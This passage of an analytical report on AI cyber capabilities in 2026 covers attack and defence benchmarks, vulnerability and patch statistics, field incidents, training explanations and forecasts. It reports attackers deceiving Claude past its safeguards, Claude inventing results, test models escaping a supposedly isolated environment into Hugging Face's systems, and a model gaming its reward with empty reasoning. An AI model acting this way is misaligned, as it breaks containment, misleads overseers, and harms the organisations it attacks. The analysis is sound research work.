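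Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) count successes in this stricter way in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In their experiments, a "red" agent attacks a web application and writes a report that includes the faulty code and a working attack. A "blue" agent uses the report to write a patch, then restarts the application to check that it still runs. The red agent attacks again, and the cycle repeats for five rounds. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

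The blue agent's success rate reached 80% by the third round and 90% by the fifth, and none of its patches disrupted the service. In a comparison system whose agents cooperated instead of competing, up to 60% of cases ended in disruption. The competing agents also used over 18% fewer tokens, apparently because the blue agent could work from a precise report of a successful attack instead of searching the whole program.

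This shows that a skilled attacking agent can make a defending agent better. The 90% is harder to interpret because it depends on how good the red agent was. A patch that stops GPT-5.2 may not stop GPT-6 Astra. The blue agent also had the source code and a full description of each flaw, whereas a company that has just discovered an intrusion often has neither. A correct patch still has to reach the people who need it, which is difficult when maintainers have a large backlog of unfixed flaws.

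### Whether a model that is good at attack is good at defence

*Beyond Success Rate* offers the most direct comparison because it tested the same models on both attack and defence. The attack tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles. The defence tasks were 31 questions about two recorded intrusions, which the models had to answer by searching the logs.

| Model | Attack puzzles solved | Investigation points earned |
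|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.1% | 75.2% |

The best attacker and the best investigator were different models. GPT-5.4 Mini solved fewer than a third of the puzzles, partly because it had a smaller budget for them, but it earned more points as an investigator than DeepSeek V4 Flash.

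Across all the models, though, skill at attack and skill at investigation tend to go together. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.7 across 14 models, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This figure leaves out one model that refused every attack puzzle and another with an unusually small budget, and it uses the GPT-5.6 models' scores from after OpenAI had verified the testers' account. Weak models are generally weak at both skills. Among the ten models that solved more than 70% of the attack puzzles, the correlation falls to about 0.4, so a strong model's skill at attack is a poor guide to its skill at investigation.

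These scores may partly reflect memorization, because the recorded intrusions have been public for years. Given the questions but no logs, Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. GPT-5.6 Terra earned only 18.4% without the logs but 92.1% with them, so its high score is better evidence of investigative skill.

Some skills serve both attackers and defenders. Someone who understands a memory error well enough to exploit it has done much of the work of repairing it. Reverse engineering helps an attacker find flaws in a gateway and helps a defender work out what an intruder's program does. Both also need to form a guess, choose a tool to test it and read the result correctly.

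Defenders need skills that attack tests barely measure. They have to know what is normal for a particular employee or machine, decide when they have looked hard enough to dismiss an alert, and judge whether a response would do more harm than the intrusion. An attacker who finds nothing on one server can try the next, but a defender who finds nothing may close the case. GPT-4.1 did this far too readily.

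Simulations provide conflicting evidence about whether attack or defence is harder for language models. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation*, used language models as the attackers in CAGE 4 and found that they couldn't sustain a long attack on their own. These models had at most 70 billion parameters, so they were far from the strongest available. The poor defensive result in CAGE 4 may therefore have more to do with the simulator, or with small models, than with defence itself. But Shaikh and colleagues cite an earlier study, in a different simulator, in which language models attacked as well as or better than agents trained by reinforcement learning in most scenarios.

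Defence is much less well measured than attack, so low scores on these tests don't prove low ability. None of the defence tests includes GPT-6 Astra, which has produced many of the strongest attack results. Canale tested Gemini 4, but at a low reasoning setting. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so they provide no evidence about defence. Few of the tests measure how long human analysts take on the same cases or how often they are wrong, so nobody can yet say whether a model that misses a third of attacks is worse than a tired analyst.

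## What deployed systems have done outside the laboratory

In a laboratory test, the testers choose the target and record every attempt. Attackers outside the laboratory face companies with real customers, years of accumulated software and staff who may notice them. A success against such a company is better evidence that a skill works in practice than a success on a range like Zero Energy.

Field records are a poor guide to how often AI attacks succeed. Suppose attackers used AI against 1,000 companies and got into ten. Investigators might hear of five of the intrusions and none of the 990 failures, so they couldn't calculate a success rate. They also seldom know how much a person helped. The best-hidden intrusions are the least likely to be discovered, so the records probably make AI attackers look easier to detect than they are.

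AI companies can see some attacks directly because the attackers use their models. However, the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may use other models to avoid being watched. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, also warns that its count of zero-day attacks may be incomplete.

### How many flaws AI finds and how many attackers use

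By mid-November 2026, the organisations that number newly found security flaws had recorded more than 100,000 for the year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) attributes the figure to VulnCheck, an American company that sells data on vulnerabilities and credits AI with most of the increase. In June, an international association of security teams still expected only about 66,000 for the whole year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Some of the growth comes from VulnCheck and the code-hosting site GitHub adding old flaws to the lists.

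Software companies are finding many of these flaws themselves. Microsoft fixed 1,411 in October, compared with just over 1,100 in all of 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026)). In July, Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update, compared with 11 in a similar update a year earlier. Google had found 401 of the 433 itself (Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026)).

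These totals are strong evidence that AI can find real flaws in live products on a scale that people never managed. They are weaker evidence of how hard the flaws were to find, because a company that searches more code will find more flaws of every kind. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that, of Microsoft's October flaws, only about one in twenty was "critical" and attackers were already using just one.

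VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at around 1.4% and says it has stayed stable. A stable share of a much larger total means many more exploited flaws. The table shows how many flaws VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in each period. The last row subtracts the first-half figure from the 1,363 it had added by mid-November.

| Period | Flaws added to the exploited list | Average per month |
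|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 884 | 74 |
| January to June 2026 | Nearly 500 | About 80 |
| July to mid-November 2026 | About 860 | About 190 |

The 2025 figure comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). The early 2026 figure comes from the same magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

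In July, Business Standard reported that the US government's catalogue showed no rise in exploited flaws. VulnCheck's later figures suggest exploitation has more than doubled since then. VulnCheck may also have got better at detecting it, and its figures don't show which attackers used AI.

In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck could trace to AI-assisted discovery. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. This figure can't measure what attackers do with AI, because the 1,061 are mostly flaws that researchers found and reported to get them fixed. An attacker who found a flaw with AI would keep quiet about it.

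### Why fixes lag behind discoveries

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws, reports them to the maintainers, and keeps a public ledger of the results. In November VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

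According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 fixes, while only 217 flaws have the status "fixed" in the ledger for the same date. The dashboard's figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Patched, according to the dashboard | Marked fixed in the ledger |
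|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | Not given |
| Early September | Not given | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

The May figures are from a message on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list, and the September ones are from an earlier review by VulnCheck. Maintainers have fixed either 4% or 12% of what Anthropic has reported to them, depending on the count. Both shares are low, but the trend also depends on which count is used. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity points to only 15 new fixes in two months, while the dashboard shows 208.

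Garrity also compares the 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings that Anthropic lists. But those findings were unchecked candidates when they entered the list, and maintainers have not been told about most of them. According to Anthropic (2026), human review limits how many it reports.

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and judged 94.2% to be real flaws. That rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may choose not to fix, and it excludes the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without the firms' review. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to decide on nine. Curl is a harder test than most software because its code has been examined very thoroughly. Still, Anthropic's raw reports are probably much less reliable than that 94.2% rate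 would indicate.

AI has written patches fairly well in controlled tests, and the backlog isn't evidence against that, because many of the reports are waiting for a person to confirm the flaw or agree to a change. Microsoft can pay people to do this and now fixes more than a thousand flaws a month, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Customers then need time to install the fixes.

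### Attacks by people using AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes this as the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous attack at scale. The attackers falsely told Claude that it was doing defensive testing. It then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, from reconnaissance to sorting the stolen data. People stepped in at four to six points in each intrusion, according to the professional association ISACA.

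An AI that does 90% of the work may still provide much less than 90% of the skill. In this campaign, people built the system around the model, and the few decisions they kept may have been the hardest. The group broke into only a few of its targets. The model also overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work. The campaign took place months before Mythos Preview, so it is weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

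In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a case involving a more difficult skill, the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals planned a mass attack on users of a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google had high confidence that an AI had helped to find the flaw and build the exploit, partly because the code included a made-up severity score. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals made mistakes in using the exploit, which probably hindered them, and that the developer has since fixed the flaw.

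In November, Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise since September in much less sophisticated attacks by people using AI agents. Some of these attacks broke into systems or put services out of action. The attackers used security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*). The NCSC said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but used no new flaws. Many didn't need a known software flaw, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, because weak passwords and other neglected problems were enough. AI could take minutes to find a weakness that had gone unnoticed for years.

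### Real systems entered during tests

In the summer of 2026, companies including OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated environment. They found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Business Standard cites a Bloomberg report that this took hours and would probably have taken a person weeks.

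Hugging Face is a working company, and nobody had prepared its systems for a test, so this is better evidence of skill on live targets than any cyber range provides. It is also stronger evidence than the espionage campaign, because no human attacker was choosing the next step. But a few incidents can't show how often a model would succeed against such companies.

### Why damage has not kept pace with test results

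Official British figures show no clear surge in serious attacks before the autumn. In April the NCSC was handling four "nationally significant" incidents a week, about the same rate as the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). ITPro reports that the NCSC's annual report then listed only 80 such incidents for the year to August, a total that four a week would pass in about five months. The NCSC has probably changed how it counts, so the lower figure isn't good evidence of a fall.

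Meanwhile, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest range for $168 a run. An important reason for the gap is that most attackers aren't using a model like that with its safeguards off. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, then a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On The Last Ones, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. On ExploitBench, it took over the program in none of the 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the strongest closed models.

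Safeguards explain part of this because they make the closed models harder to misuse, but they aren't enough on their own. The spies got past Claude's safeguards by lying to it, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Anthropic said in May that no company had strong enough safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), and it held back the general release of Mythos-class models for that reason. The NCSC's account is consistent with safeguards and restricted access having kept most attackers on weaker or stolen tools, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

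Limited ability has also held back attacks, at least with the models and people involved so far. Claude's invented results slowed the spies down, and the criminals in Google's case bungled a working exploit. In March the NCSC said AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Much of the attack material people publish with AI's help is also worthless. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits are now common after a major flaw becomes public, and that many supposed exploits on GitHub contain no exploit code. But the Hugging Face incident shows that such limits don't always stop the best models.

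Attackers may also have little reason to use AI's most advanced skills. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large British organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. A criminal who can guess a password does not need a new browser exploit, and using a zero-day risks revealing it.

Cheap AI gives criminals a reason to attack more targets. The NCSC put the cost of one full attempt on a simulated company network at about £65 in early 2026. If one in twenty attempts against small companies succeeded, each success would cost £1,300, and an extortionist who made more than that per success on average would profit. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, expects this to hurt small operators in sectors such as water and healthcare, which skilled attackers may previously have thought not worth the effort. The attacks recorded since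 September look more like this pattern than like a wave of new kinds of attack.

Defenders have gained from AI as well. According to VulnCheck, about 23% of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 came under attack on or before the day they were published, down from 29% in 2025. The number of such flaws also fell, to roughly 117 from about 128 per half-year in 2025. The share should have risen if attackers were finding new flaws faster than software companies, so defenders were at least keeping up, although some secret attacks from those months may still come to light. However, a fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use it to locate the flaw. In ExploitBench, models had access to the patch when they built exploits.

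Under-reporting could hide a great deal of spying. Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using its service, but a group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record with an AI company. A successful spy also causes no outage and sends no ransom demand. Widespread sabotage or extortion is much harder to hide, so under-reporting is a poor explanation for the lack of visible disruption.

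The timing best fits a delay between the release of AI tools and a rise in attacks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, free agent-based attack tools spread during the year, and both the NCSC's reports and VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws rose in the second half. Attackers are also acting sooner after a flaw becomes public. VulnCheck's median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, and it has fallen further since. Some of this fall may reflect the larger number of new flaws, because more of the flaws available to attackers are now recent. But some attackers are certainly quick, since VulnCheck recorded the first attempt to exploit flaws in a supermarket refrigeration controller within two hours of publishing them.

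## Why skill in one cyber field may carry over to others

AI has improved much faster in some branches of cybersecurity than in others. The best models can write exploits for heavily defended software, but they have done much worse in the few tests of evasion and live defence. Whether the weak branches will catch up without special effort depends partly on why the strong ones improved. If models became better hackers because they became better programmers and reasoners, the same gains should eventually reach every branch. But if they improved because developers trained them to write exploits, they may need separate training for the other branches.

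### Cyber skill as a by-product of general ability

In April 2026, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's cyber skills to broader improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, writing that it "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" (quoted by Koyalwar in *Watching Agents Work*). The Decoder reports that AISI took a similar view after testing GPT-5.5. It considered the skills it had first seen in Mythos Preview to be a by-product of gains in the same three areas.

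There is good reason to expect skill in one cyber field to carry over to others, because cyber tasks draw on more general skills. To find a memory error, a model has to read unfamiliar code and work out what each part does to the data, as it would when fixing an ordinary bug. To move through a network, it has to pursue a goal for hours and recover from mistakes, which any long computer task requires.

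Tarun Koyalwar, an AI researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, studied how AI models attack websites when nobody gives them a method. Claude models up to Opus 4.8 and four open-weight models attacked 54 practice sites without source code or hints. They usually recognised a likely flaw from something on the page and tested it straight away, and seldom worked through a site methodically as a professional tester would. Of 54 failed runs, only one failed because the model didn't find the flaw. In 46, the model attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack. In one run, the model worked out the whole attack but failed because an "&" in a web form was wrongly encoded.

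Koyalwar concludes that the models learned to hack from public text. That's plausible, but an outsider can't tell from a model's behaviour what it was trained on. The models' failures are more informative, because if most of them come from poor execution, a model that becomes more careful in general should improve at many kinds of attack.

Opus 5 provides better evidence. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. The table compares both models with Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own tests. In OSS-Fuzz, a model has to find a flaw in up-to-date open-source software and then exploit it. In the Firefox test, the model starts from known crashes.

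| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model at least caused a memory error | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: takeovers in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: success rate on nine scenarios | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 falls short of Mythos 5 mainly in exploitation, but it still improved greatly on Opus 4.8 there, with takeovers on ExploitBench rising from two to 99. Anthropic says it trained neither Opus model on cyber tasks, so general improvement can evidently raise skill at exploitation a lot, too.

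It also helped with attacks on networks. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5, which completed The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts, about as well as the Mythos models. It reached step 22 of 23 on Doing Life, a newer range with antivirus software on every machine. That was further than any model AISI had tested before, although the Mythos models completed more steps on average. It also completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 on the industrial range, Cooling Tower, but neither model finished.

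Opus 5 was not trained on cyber tasks, but it could still have encountered the subject in its training data. Public web pages contain many descriptions of exploits, and the data also included text written by other models, some of which may have been better at hacking. Mythos 5 may also differ from Opus 5 in size and many other ways, so its lead at exploitation doesn't necessarily come from cyber training.

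### The case for targeted training

Beren Millidge, who works on training AI models, proposes a different explanation in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026). Millidge suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model seriously trained to attack and defend computers, but had no inside information and calls the idea highly speculative.

Mythos Preview improved enormously on cyber tasks, substantially at software engineering and less at most other things. Millidge says that making a model larger and training it on more text produces broad but modest gains. In Millidge's experience, a spike in one skill usually means that the developer has built practice tasks for it, as happened with maths and programming contests in 2025.

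Cyberattacks are also almost ideal practice tasks. Models can attack an enormous variety of free software, and checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. Anthropic already had isolated practice computers and tools that it used to train models to write software. It also regularly tested its models' cyber skills for safety reasons, and Millidge suspects it could have turned those tests into training tasks fairly easily.

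Millidge thinks models have a lot of unused capacity that such training can bring out. If so, the main shortage is of good practice tasks, and a giant model isn't essential. In April, Millidge expected that the same kind of training could probably bring existing open-weight models to a similar level within a year.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, which Millidge doesn't discuss. The word "explicitly" could allow for some indirect training, since teaching a model to fix ordinary bugs in low-level code would also teach it a lot about memory errors. But if Anthropic gave Mythos Preview no practice at attacks, Millidge is wrong about where its skills came from. Targeted training could still be very effective, and could explain gains in other models.

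### How a model learns from tasks a program can check

The method Millidge has in mind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A team at Cisco used it to train a small security model, Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, describe in detail. The main loop has four steps:

1. The model receives a task, such as identifying the type of a software flaw from its description, and writes five separate answers.
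2. A program marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software compares each mark with the average of the five. If two answers are right, the average is 0.4, so each right answer is 0.6 above it and each wrong one is 0.4 below.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting version.

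The loop then repeats with new tasks. To teach hacking, a developer would replace the five answers with five attacks on a practice machine, and the program would check whether each attack retrieved a hidden string.

If all five attempts fail, their scores all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has only about a 5% chance of at least one success in a group of five, while a model that succeeds in 20% has about a 67% chance. Millidge similarly argues that skill at software engineering gave models enough early successes for training on attacks to work. General ability therefore partly determines how much a model can learn from targeted training.

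The loop also trains a model only on what the program checks. In an early version of the Cisco training, the model learned to give correct final answers with empty or meaningless reasoning, sometimes just "No". Yang and colleagues had to add a penalty for missing or trivial reasoning. Similarly, a program that checks only for the hidden string would reward a noisy attack as much as a quiet one.

### What each explanation predicts

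If general ability fully explains models' cybersecurity skills, they should improve in every branch as they get better at coding and reasoning. They may improve faster in some branches than in others, since some tests are harder. But a large improvement in general ability that left performance in one branch unchanged would need explaining.

If targeted training explains the gains, exploitation should improve fastest because a program can confirm that an exploit runs. Evasion, judgement and live defence should lag. Few training tasks are likely to include a realistic security team to evade. Judgements, such as whether an odd login matters, often have no certain answer to check against, and successes in live defence are often invisible.

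The results fit targeted training fairly well. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Much of the jump came from exploitation tests and AISI's simulated networks. Epoch couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding flaws, because spending on searching for them had also risen sharply. GPT-6 Astra's flat evasion score and the uneven results on defensive work are also consistent with targeted training.

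But general ability could produce a similar pattern. As with long network attacks, a modest rise in reliability at each step can produce many more complete exploits, which may partly explain Opus 5's jump from two takeovers to 99. The evasion test was also very small. CyScenarioBench includes simulated employees and defences that react, and Opus 5, without cyber training, did better on it than Opus 4.8. That result doesn't isolate evasion, but it makes it less likely that general gains are useless to attackers whenever someone is watching.

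The evidence from defence is also mixed. Across models of very different strength, attack and investigation scores tend to rise together, as we would expect if both depend on general ability, but they do so much less among the models that are best at attacking. Only one benchmark in Epoch's index is explicitly about defence, so the index can't resolve the question. The attack on HAWK doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because cryptanalysis depends on general mathematical skill and also produces results that a program can often check.

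Both explanations are probably partly right. General ability seems to raise the starting level in most branches, and targeted practice can then raise particular skills much further. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* describes experiments during training to reduce that model's cyber skills more than its other skills. Some of the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in comparisons such as the one on ExploitBench may therefore come from Anthropic limiting Opus 4.7's cyber skills.

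### What security training adds to small models

Specialised models show the effect of targeted training more directly because their developers publish how they made them. Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It trained the model on a large collection of security text, then on about two million worked examples, just over a quarter of them about security, and finally with the loop of tasks and checks.

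Cisco's newer specialised model scored 69.1% on questions about cyber threats, compared with 65.0% for its predecessor and 69.2% for a general Llama model with nearly nine times as many parameters. It correctly identified the type of a published flaw 75.3% of the time, more often than any other model in the comparison, and 70.4% of the time on a similar test that used recent flaws it hadn't seen. On most general tests, it did about as well as the ordinary Llama model of its size.

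Alibaba's security laboratory reports a larger gain in *XekRung Technical Report* (2026). Its model, XekRung, is a version of Qwen3-8B, a small general model. Security training raised the average score on 15 security benchmarks from 72.01% to 81.04%, while the average on 35 general benchmarks fell only from 73.31% to 72.54%. The drop was probably small because the training data was mixed. About 30% of the tasks in XekRung's reinforcement learning were general reasoning problems, and Cisco's training data also included maths and general instructions.

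The same comparison gives some evidence that general ability helps with security tasks. Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning averaged 68.54% on Alibaba's security benchmarks, less than Qwen3-8B scored before Alibaba's security training. A better general model can therefore beat a specialised one of the same size, although Alibaba chose the benchmarks and ran the comparison.

Neither model provides much evidence about attacks on real systems. Most of the benchmarks test knowledge or analysis, such as choosing the right answer to a question about a known threat. They don't show whether practising exploitation would make a model better at hiding from a security team.

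### Whether models need instructions for each field

If a model needs expert instructions for every new kind of target, its skills will spread only as fast as people can write those instructions. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment on this question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted each of 15 hacking puzzles three times with each of four amounts of written guidance, for 180 runs in all.

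| Guidance | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tools only | 35 of 45 (77.8%) |
| Lessons from earlier attempts | 37 of 45 (82.2%) |
| Step-by-step methods and attack templates | 38 of 45 (84.4%) |
| All of the above | 39 of 45 (86.7%) |

The full set of guidance added 8.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6, so the experiment doesn't show that guidance is useless. One puzzle required the model to infer a secret from how long a program took to respond. The model solved it twice in three attempts with the step-by-step methods but only once with the full set, apparently because the extra lessons led it to an unsuitable technique.

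Chacko and colleagues suggest that the tools made most of the guidance unnecessary. When a model tries something and immediately gets a clear result, it can correct its own method. In an earlier study of many fields, similar guidance raised success by 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering. If this explanation is right, guidance will matter more for investigations and evasion, where the results of a decision may come late or never. But the puzzles may also have been too easy to leave much room for improvement, and the experiment used only one model.

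In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect skills to carry over poorly. Programming projects tend to share tools and ways of working, so a better way of searching code helps with many of them. But security targets each need different tools and techniques, even when they have the same type of flaw, so a method that breaks into one remote-access gateway may not work on another.

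Fan and colleagues' own results partly address this concern. They built a system that studies each failed attack and rewrites its own scaffold before trying again. On average across four open-weight models and several sets of attack tasks, the share of tasks it solved was 13.6 percentage points higher than the share the original agent solved in 16 separate attempts. The models' parameters didn't change, so the ability to adapt to a new target may carry over even where particular techniques do not. They tested this only on attacks, where a program could confirm success.

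### Arguments for lasting limits

Hidden information is one obstacle that might remain however capable models become. An intruder can't see the whole network, and a failed attack may produce only a dropped connection or no reply. Better reasoning can't reveal a fact that has left no trace in anything the intruder has seen.

The best reply is that people face the same limit, and that a persistent system can learn a lot from many small clues. In one of Fan and colleagues' puzzles, a website never displayed its secret data but answered certain requests differently depending on whether a guess was true. Only 4.1% of 1,096 competing teams had solved it. The original agent failed, but after rewriting itself, the system used those answers to recover an administrator's login details. Seven yes-or-no answers can identify any one of 128 characters, so 140 answers are enough to recover a 20-character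 password.

In a monitored network, though, each request could also get the intruder caught. If every request had a 0.5% chance of raising an alarm that someone acted on, an intruder would have only about an even chance of sending 140 unnoticed. Hidden information may therefore limit an AI's stealth more than it limits what the AI can eventually find out.

Opponents who adapt are another obstacle. A defender who notices an attack can change passwords, set traps or switch off a service, and an attacker can change tactics in response. Skill learned against an opponent's earlier behavior may then be of little use, as happened when KEEP, a trained defender, faced a changed attacker.

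However, models can train against opponents that also improve. XekRung's developers already use a form of self-play on vulnerabilities, and agents that alternately attacked and repaired the same web applications produced better patches. A general model can also change its plan during an attack without new training. But a model may learn to beat the kinds of opponents it faces in training and still do badly against others. Even an AI that surpasses every human attacker may fail to get in if the defenders use equally good AI.

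The scarcity of practice on live networks is probably the strongest of these arguments, at least for the next few models. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, most of them failures at first, and no hospital or water company would allow thousands of attacks on its working systems. Even capture-the-flag puzzles can be difficult to use. XekRung's developers found it impractical to run the puzzles' original environments during training, so one model attempted each puzzle while another used the known solution to simulate the computer's replies.

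Developers can avoid much of this problem by having models practice on copies of real systems. An exploit for a real browser works the same way on a practice computer, and a simulated network can run real operating systems and security software. Better general ability should also reduce how much practice a model needs. People become experts without attacking thousands of live networks. GPT-6 Astra took over Zero Energy without a planted route to follow.

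Copies are least useful when success depends heavily on how people or machinery behave. A simulated security team may not get tired, suspicious or distracted in the ways a real one does. Testing whether an intruder can stay hidden from a real team for six months also takes six months. Practice on copies will therefore probably help with exploitation and movement through office networks well before it helps with long-term evasion or precise control of a chlorine plant.

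### An experiment to separate the explanations

The clearest test would start with four copies of the same capable model. Three would get different kinds of extra training, each using the same amount of computing power. The first would practise general coding, mathematics and long computer tasks, with all security material removed. The second would practise exploitation with automatic checks. The third would also practise attacks, but would get no reward if it set off an alarm. The fourth would get no extra training.

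The testers would then compare the copies on targets new to all of them, covering exploitation, cryptanalysis, evasion, investigation, live defence and industrial equipment. All the copies would need the same scaffold, because a good scaffold can supply much of the apparent skill. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a system around a very small model, and the system found all nine flaws planted in a program. Without the system's hand-made parts, the same model found none of the flaws by crashing the program and correctly pointed to the faulty line for only two.

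If the copy with general training improved everywhere, and did about as well at exploitation as the copy that had practised it, general ability would be the better explanation. If exploitation rose sharply only in the copies that had practised attacks, targeted training would be. Testing whether practice at exploitation also improved investigation and evasion would help most in predicting how widely AI's skills will extend. If evasion improved only in the copy that lost its reward when it set off alarms, developers would probably have to train for it separately.

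No published study has done this with a leading model. The comparisons of XekRung with Qwen3-8B and of Opus 5 with Mythos 5 each cover part of it, but neither includes a copy of the same model with an equal amount of general training. The experiment would be expensive with a leading model, and a small model might fail too many of the hard tasks for the results to be informative. AI companies could more cheaply test the versions of a model they save during training and publish the cyber scores from before and after each stage.

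## Forecasts of how soon AI will lead in every field

Without an experiment like that, nobody knows how well progress in one branch of cybersecurity predicts progress in the others. Forecasters have either extended the trend from one set of tasks or asked people for their judgement. No well-known forecast gives a date or a probability for AI leading in every field.

### Extending one trend

AISI put the 80% time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, at 16 minutes. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, which is 45 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 5.5 times to match it. At AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, that would take about 26 months, until November 2027. At its earlier estimate of 8 months, it would take about 44 months, until May 2029.

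Two models that appeared in April 2026, seven months after Sonnet 4.5, nearly always solved the suite's six longest tasks. If their horizon was 12 hours, the horizon of leading models had doubled every five or six weeks since Sonnet 4.5.

But nobody measured a 12-hour horizon, because when a model hardly ever fails on the longest tasks, its results don't show the task length at which its success rate would drop to 80%. Six tasks are also too few to represent all work of that length. A model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of solving all six in a random set, and repeating the same six wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

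The curve also has to fit the shorter tasks, some of which the models failed. In its July analysis of computing effort, AISI estimated the frontier 80% horizon at roughly two hours, with the same limit of 2.5 million tokens. An increase from 16 minutes to two hours is nearly three doublings. If the two analyses are comparable, the horizon doubled about every 2.4 months between September and April, which is twice as fast as the earlier trend but far slower than a doubling every five or six weeks.

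Starting again from two hours in April 2026, the horizon would reach 12 hours in October 2026 at the faster rate, or in April 2027 at 4.7 months per doubling. Two new models therefore made the forecast date seven to 13 months earlier. AISI calls its curve "an imperfect model" and says it isn't a prediction.

The date for a more ambitious target also depends heavily on the doubling time. A working month of 170 hours is 14 times as long as 12 hours, which is 3.8 doublings. Those would take another nine months if each doubling takes 2.4 months, or 31 months if each takes 8 months.

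### How earlier expectations turned out

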